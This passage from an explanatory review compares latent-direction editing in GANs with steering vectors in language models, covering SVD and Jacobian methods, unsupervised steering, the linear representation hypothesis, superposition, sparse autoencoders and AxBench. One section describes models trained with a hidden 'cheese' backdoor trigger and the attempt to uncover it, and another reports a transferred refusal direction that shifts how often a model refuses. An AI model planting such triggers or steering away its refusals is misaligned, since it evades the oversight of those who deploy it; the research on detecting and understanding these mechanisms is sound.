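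This differs from SeFa because, in a GAN without skip connections from the code, everything about the image passes through the first matrix. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every layer, so no matrix inside a layer handles all of it. The singular vectors of one matrix describe what one component reads or writes, and other components may compensate when that component changes.

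For GANs, PCA of the activations and singular vectors of the weights give exactly the same directions under special conditions. The agreement seems to be weaker in transformers. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular vectors of trained weights with the principal axes of the activations. The two overlap considerably wherever the singular values differ from those expected from a random matrix. These differences occur among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, so keeping only the top directions, as SeFa does, can miss structure that the model has learned.

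*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, from 2026, uses the same calculation as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which must be trained on large numbers of activations. It splits the MLP matrices into perpendicular parts and argues that working directly on the weights avoids the errors a trained substitute introduces. Researchers have also rewritten a model's entire next-token computation for a particular input as one equivalent linear map. They found that the map's singular vectors correspond to recognisable concepts, which they could insert into unrelated text.

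### Vectors trained to cause a large change

The nearest relative of Voynov and Babenko's method trains vectors through a fixed model. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector θ at an early layer and adjust it so that the activations at a later layer change as much as possible. Let Δᵢₜ(θ) be the change at token t of prompt i. The method maximises

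Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Δᵢₜ(θ)‖ᵖ )^(1/q) subject to ‖θ‖ = R.

The exponent p controls how the change spreads over the tokens. In a prompt with two tokens, changes of length 3 and 4 score the same as changes of 5 and 0 when p = 2 and q = 1, since both give 25. When p = 4, the first pair scores 337 and the second 625, so training tends to concentrate the change on one token. Mack and Turner use p = 2 by default. The value of q mainly affects how well the training starts.

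The radius R serves the same purpose as the length limit in Voynov and Babenko's method. If it is too small, the text doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts tested, a range of intermediate values changed the kind of text the model wrote while keeping it fluent. Random vectors of the same length mostly reworded the original answer, if they had any effect. One reason may be that two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space have a typical cosine of only about 0.03, so a random vector has only a small component along any particular direction that later layers use.

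The method finds varied vectors by starting training from different random points, which lead to different solutions, and optionally by requiring the vectors to be perpendicular. It does not use a second network to check that the vectors have different effects.

Mack and Turner tested the method on arithmetic. They gave a small model, Qwen-1.8B, a prompt with one solved example that stated only the answer, followed by a new question: if a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7, what is a × b? With this prompt the model tends to answer at once, and when they varied the numbers it was right only 11 per cent of the time. They trained 32 vectors on the original prompt alone, and seven of them made the model reason step by step. With one of these, the model first repeated the wrong answer, 80, then worked out 11 × 9 = 99. The same vector raised accuracy on other numbers to 63 per cent.

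The method used no information about step-by-step reasoning, which makes this a good example of discovery without labels. However, the result covers only one selected vector and one type of question, and the model gave long explanations for some numbers but a single line for others.

Another vector, trained on a larger model, made the model answer questions as if they were about the video game Minecraft, including how to tame a cat and how to mine for diamonds. The steered model also wrongly recommended fish for taming a wolf, although the unsteered model correctly named bones when asked about wolves in Minecraft. The vector changed the context but also disturbed some of the model's knowledge, much as an edit to a face can change features other than the intended one.

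Mack and Turner also built a test with known answers, comparable to the computer-drawn images used for GANs. They trained models to solve the arithmetic questions normally, but to declare their love of cheese when a question began with a = 0 + 0. They then trained 100 vectors on one ordinary question. Two per cent of the vectors produced the cheese response in the base version of Qwen-1.8B, and one per cent in the chat version. The method failed on a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition for multiplication when a was 4 + 2. They had tuned the settings by hand, so someone who did not know what was hidden might get worse results.

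In the discussion of Mack and Turner's post, readers raised the more basic doubt that a trained vector can push activations to values that no real text produces. Such a vector would show what a network can be made to do rather than how it normally works. StyleGAN has the same problem when a search in its style space leaves the region used in training. The cheese test is evidence against the strongest version of this doubt, because the behaviour in that test was in the model before anyone trained a vector.

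Perpendicular vectors can also have similar effects. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes a search that started from one of these trained vectors and found others, perpendicular to it, that activate very similar behaviour. A vector found by training may therefore be one of many for the same behaviour, and requiring vectors to be perpendicular does not guarantee variety. Separately, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) finds that even steering vectors that work on average have unreliable effects for many behaviours.

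### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

For small R, Mack and Turner's objective turns into a familiar problem. The change Δᵢₜ(θ) is then close to Jᵢₜθ, where Jᵢₜ is the Jacobian of the later activations with respect to the added vector. With p = 2 and q = 1, the objective becomes

θᵀ(Σ JᵢₜᵀJᵢₜ)θ,

and the best θ is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This is SeFa's calculation with the first weight matrix replaced by the Jacobian of many layers, as Ramesh and colleagues did for GANs.

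A reader asked whether singular vectors could replace the training. The reply was that the leading eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian at θ = 0 had no interesting effect in Qwen-1.8B on one prompt, whatever their length. Since Δ is zero at θ = 0, that Hessian is exactly twice the matrix in the formula above, so this was a very small test of singular vectors. The result suggests that useful vectors depend on how the model responds to larger steps.

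*Deep Causal Transcoding*, the follow-up to Mack and Turner's post, examined the question more thoroughly. It first averages the change in later activations over all tokens and prompts, which removes effects that point in opposite directions at different tokens. It then approximates the averaged change Δ(θ) by a small network,

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αₖ s(vₖ · θ)uₖ.

Each vₖ is a candidate steering vector, uₖ is the change it causes at the later layer, and αₖ is its strength. The function s can be linear, quadratic or exponential. The fit spans at least about ten layers because most small disturbances are expected to die out over that distance, leaving only the ones that matter.

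In the linear version, if the vₖ are perpendicular to one another and so are the uₖ, the best fit is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian. But this recovers the model's true directions only if those directions are perpendicular. Suppose two features of equal strength have input directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6, and perpendicular effects. Then

JᵀJ = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ,

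which has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvectors point along v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Both singular vectors are even mixtures of the two features, and neither feature appears on its own. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, cannot keep all of them perpendicular.

The quadratic version uses second derivatives. These form a three-way table of numbers, which can usually be split into simple parts in only one way, even when the parts are not perpendicular. The method can therefore recover directions that overlap, as long as they don't overlap too much. The exponential version uses information from derivatives of every order, and no theorem guarantees what it will find. It gave the best results in the experiments, and the linear version gave the least promising.

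This ranking supports the argument against requiring perpendicular directions, but it leaves open how well Jacobians can work in language models. *Deep Causal Transcoding* notes that Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) had less success with Jacobians in language models than Ramesh and colleagues had in GANs, and suggests as a theoretical explanation that the directions had to be perpendicular. It also mentions that Bushnaq and colleagues used Jacobians across only a few layers. In the discussion of the post, a researcher from the 2024 project replied that they had also tried Jacobians from every layer to the last, with little change in the results.

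### Who cites the GAN work

*Deep Causal Transcoding* gives the clearest link between the fields. It cites Ramesh and colleagues for using the Jacobian's singular vectors to find interpretable directions in GANs, and describes their approach as "essentially equivalent" to the linear version of its own method.

Mack and Turner developed their method before this link was made. When they published their first post, they knew of no earlier attempt to learn steering vectors without supervision, and their review of related work covered language models and feature detection but not image generators. A reader pointed them to the literature on GANs and diffusion models, including LatentCLR and NoiseCLR. The author replied that he had not known of NoiseCLR, and that part of its loss closely matched an idea in the post's list of future work, which was to make a vector's effects similar across prompts.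 He guessed that combining this with the search for large changes would work best. Researchers have since applied a contrastive objective to language models, on the assumption that changing a behaviour requires changing only a few underlying concepts.

In the 2026 conference paper *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues cite LatentCLR and NoiseCLR alongside Mack and Turner's work as examples of one family of methods, which they call unsupervised latent direction discovery.

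The other parallels are visible mainly in hindsight. Subramani and colleagues present their vectors as an alternative to fine-tuning and text autoencoders. The researchers who computed singular vectors of GPT-2's weights based their argument on superposition and earlier studies of transformers. Their readers compared the result with latent semantic analysis, an older technique that applies the same decomposition to a table of words and documents. PCA and singular values are standard tools in both fields, so the resemblance to GANSpace and SeFa is not evidence that either influenced the work on language models.

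## How far the comparison with language models holds

Editing a GAN's latent code and steering a language model both assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a vector space. Measuring how far a vector lies along that direction then shows how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction strengthens it. For language models, researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

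They also complain that the hypothesis is often too vague to test. The strong claim that models represent every feature as a direction has known counterexamples, while the weaker claim that they represent some features this way is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not among the "some".

### Reading and writing a concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the claim precise for a model's last layer. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it has a learned vector γ(y) for every word y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear":

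- Subspace: γ(queen) − γ(king) points the same way as γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences.
- Measurement: a linear function of λ(x) predicts whether the next word will be male or female.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to λ(x) changes the gender of the next word and nothing else.

The formula for the probabilities connects the three, since

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

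If the output vectors γ of all male–female word pairs differ along one direction, that direction can also be used to read gender from the text so far. Changing the gender of the next word generally requires a different vector, v. Adding v to λ(x), the model's representation of the text, changes the log ratio of the probabilities of "queen" and "king" by v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), and the same holds for any other pair of words. So v must have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that should stay the same.

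Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) makes female words more likely, but it also raises the log ratio of French to English by 0.6. Subtracting the French component from the gender direction and rescaling the result to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). Adding this vector raises the log ratio for gender by 0.8 without changing the ratio of French to English. Shen and colleagues used the same calculation to age a face without adding glasses.

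Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, the differences between matching words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. They also steered the model's prediction of the word after "Long live the". Without steering, "king" was the most likely next word. A large enough step along the gender direction made "queen" the most likely and dropped "king" from the top five.

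These definitions require pairs of opposites, but many concepts have no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to features such as whether a text is about an animal.

The theory fits actual steering less well, because it covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues report that experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has a full explanation. They recommend stating the model, layer, feature and dataset with every claim. A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers trained on its activations to distinguish black pieces from white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but accuracy reached 99 per cent when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece" instead.

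### What counts as perpendicular

Training does not determine the angles between a language model's concepts. Park and colleagues show that one can replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. This leaves every product λ · γ, and therefore every probability, unchanged. But the angles can change. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), it turns the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

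The first StyleGAN's W has the same freedom. If StyleGAN2's path length regularizer fully succeeded, it would remove most of this freedom, leaving only rotations, which preserve angles. We would then know which directions in W are perpendicular, but not which of them correspond to factors. In a language model's last layer, the probabilities determine neither, though word pairs can still identify a direction.

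Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which methods are affected by a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah, it also turns the difference v between two groups' means into Av, which still leads from one group to the other. PCA may not find the corresponding directions after the change, because A can alter which directions have the most variance. Probes transform by A⁻ᵀ and steering vectors by A, although both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length.

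Whether a concept is linear may be less arbitrary. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that give identical probabilities or in none of them.

Park and colleagues propose to choose the geometry by its meaning. Concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular. Under further assumptions, the product

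⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

meets this requirement, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. It is one of a family of possible choices, and Park and colleagues have no principle for preferring it.

Under this inner product, most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, while related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same orthogonality appears "practically everywhere", including where it should not. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The angles between related concepts are therefore more informative than the nearly right angles between the others.

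### One code for an image, many vectors for a text

StyleGAN's latent vector w has 512 numbers for a whole image, while the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 has about 920,000 for a text of 100 tokens, counting every layer. Anyone who steers a language model must choose a layer and decide which tokens to change. The effects of steering can also build up, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next, whereas a GAN computes its image in one pass.

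In StyleGAN, truncation can pull an extreme w back towards the average, and StyleGAN2's regularizer makes equal steps in w change the image by more similar amounts. A language model's activations have no built-in distribution to return to, and its training normally includes no such penalty. Researchers therefore have to find a suitable step size by experiment, often separately for each concept.

### More features than dimensions

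A language model may need far more features than it has dimensions, in which case the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this arrangement, called superposition, in small networks.

Take three features in two dimensions, with the directions

n₁ = (1, 0), n₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and n₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are 120 degrees apart. The product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three features exactly.

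If the first two features are both present, the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Most texts don't mention a given bridge or programming error, but every portrait has a pose, an age and some lighting. This may make superposition less useful in a face generator's W, although that is an inference.

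The example also shows that steering can have side effects. If the second feature is present and we add n₁ to strengthen the first, the reading for the second falls from 1 to 0.5. In a real model, two features may overlap much less, but a long step can still disturb many features at once.

PCA fails to recover the features here. If each feature occurs alone and equally often, the activations have the same variance in every direction. Even if the variance differed between directions, PCA could return only two components in two dimensions.

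Networks in superposition also don't store all features equally well. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), toy networks compressed 1,000 features into a smaller space. More frequent features tended to get longer vectors. Most lengths were close to 1 or 0, so the networks represented most features either fairly well or not at all. Changing the weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, changed the amount of superposition.

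### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such overlapping directions without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the version used with Google's Gemma 2 models. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, setting every value below a learned threshold to zero. A decoder then adds up one learned direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

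‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z).

The second term favours explanations that use few features at a time. In the example of three features, an autoencoder with the directions n₁, n₂ and n₃ needs only one feature for each activation. With the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), it would need 0.5 of (−1, 0) and 0.87 of (0, 1) to represent n₂. The penalty therefore favours the original three directions. In Jørgensen and Hansen's main experiments, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features, with about ten active at a time.

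Sparsity helps with the problem that rotations cause in W. If a code has one non-zero entry, as in (1, 0), rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives it two, so the penalty depends on the choice of axes. Yao and colleagues caution that sparsity reduces the ambiguity but does not generally remove it. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the learned features may not be a complete list, citing work by Paulo and Belrose (2026) in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

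To steer with an autoencoder, the program sets one feature's strength to a chosen value, decodes the result and adds back the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. As with GANSpace, somebody still has to work out what each feature means, though language models now write many of the labels.

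### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its concepts came from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contained it, and the supervised methods learned from these and 72 ordinary texts.

Each steered model then had to answer ten general instructions per concept, such as a request for a poem, while expressing the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on the other five. Another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

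They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in new texts. In the table, detection is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Both columns are averages over two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
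| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small change to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect a concept and steer the model with it. ReFT-r1 did far better than a difference of means, so a fixed direction can be fairly effective when trained for the purpose. But asking the model to include the concept worked best.

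In these results, methods that detected a concept well did not always steer the model well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods. Using labels to choose autoencoder features made detection much better but did not improve steering. This is what one would expect if the vector for detecting a concept generally differs from the vector for producing it.

The poor result for PCA is weaker evidence against GANSpace than it may seem, because Wu and colleagues required the first component to represent a concept chosen beforehand, whereas GANSpace users name components after seeing what they do. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because their automatic labels were often shallow, while prompting benefits from the models' training to follow instructions.

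Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help the autoencoders. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through the 9-billion-parameter model and matched its features to the tags users had given the posts. They discarded rare tags and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with the chosen features worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

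This partly answers Wu and colleagues. The best matches are by definition concepts for which the autoencoder has a good feature, while AxBench sampled its concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. The result shows that some features steer well, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder will have one for any concept a user wants.

### Where a fixed direction fails

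Braun found steering unreliable, and its effects can also change unexpectedly with strength. When Kim and Han steered for social bias, the measured bias did not rise steadily with the strength of the vector. Their direction for mathematics changed the style of the answers without making them correct more often, and at high strength the reasoning was often worse. The sign of the vector can also matter, as Subramani and colleagues found when turning negative reviews positive worked better than the reverse.

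Some features do not fit on a line. Lee and colleagues list studies that found circular representations of the days of the week and the months in language models, and spiral ones of numbers. Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday, so the same step moves Thursday back toward Wednesday. A rotation by a seventh of a turn would take each day to the next, just as curved paths in a GAN can follow an attribute whose direction changes from code to code.

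Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on its wording. Lee and colleagues count circles as counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a direction, while Yao and colleagues see no conflict with linearity if a feature may occupy a plane instead of a line. Steering a model is equally difficult under either wording, because no single vector moves every day of the week to the next.

Language models also seem more likely to represent a relation linearly when its members often appear together in the training texts. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations for common pairings, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. The finding is a correlation, but it gives some idea of where to expect a usable direction.

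### Moving directions between models

If different models arrange concepts in similar ways, a direction found in one could steer another. Kim and Han tested this with the cosine descriptions they had used to compare models. They averaged the descriptions from four models, then converted the average into a vector for a fifth model using that model's activations on the same fixed prompts.

With Mistral as the new model, changing the strength of the transferred refusal direction from −5 to +5 raised the share of refused requests by 22 percentage points on prompts like those used to find the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other test collections. Random vectors had almost no effect. The transferred direction sometimes produced more refusals than Mistral's own refusal direction.

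Gemma was again the exception. Classifiers tested on Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi after training on the other models chose the right one of ten properties for 83 per cent of prompts on average. When tested on Gemma, they were right for 16 per cent, little better than guessing. Kim and Han also chose the layer in each model where the directions agreed best across families, so the agreement probably looks stronger than it would at an arbitrary layer.

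The other four are still notably similar to one another. Park and colleagues show that the probabilities alone do not determine the geometry of the last layer, but models with similar designs and training data may end up with similar geometries anyway. Because of the failure with Gemma, one has to check for this similarity in each new family.

### Are images a good guide?

The argument for treating GANs as a precedent is that simple directions have worked in very different networks. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for controlling models through their activations, cites evidence for linear features in both vision and language models. According to the survey, not all features are linear, but the approximation is good enough for practical use. In GANs, researchers can find useful directions without labels, and one direction can work across many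 images. Refusal directions also transfer between language models, which suggests that linear control is not peculiar to one network.

One argument against the comparison is that an edit's side effects are harder to see in text than in images. A viewer can look at ten edited portraits and see at once that the glasses have changed along with the age. But an answer from a steered language model shows only its response to one question, so if the steering vector has also damaged the model's arithmetic or its knowledge of animals, nobody will notice until someone asks about them. Success with images could therefore make people too confident about edits to text.

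The contrast is only partial. People and attribute classifiers also miss changes in images, and text allows systematic tests, since a program can ask a model the same thousand questions before and after steering. AxBench did this on a small scale and found that, with every steering method, models followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased. Jørgensen and Hansen defend steering with autoencoder features, but they call it an exercise in "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.
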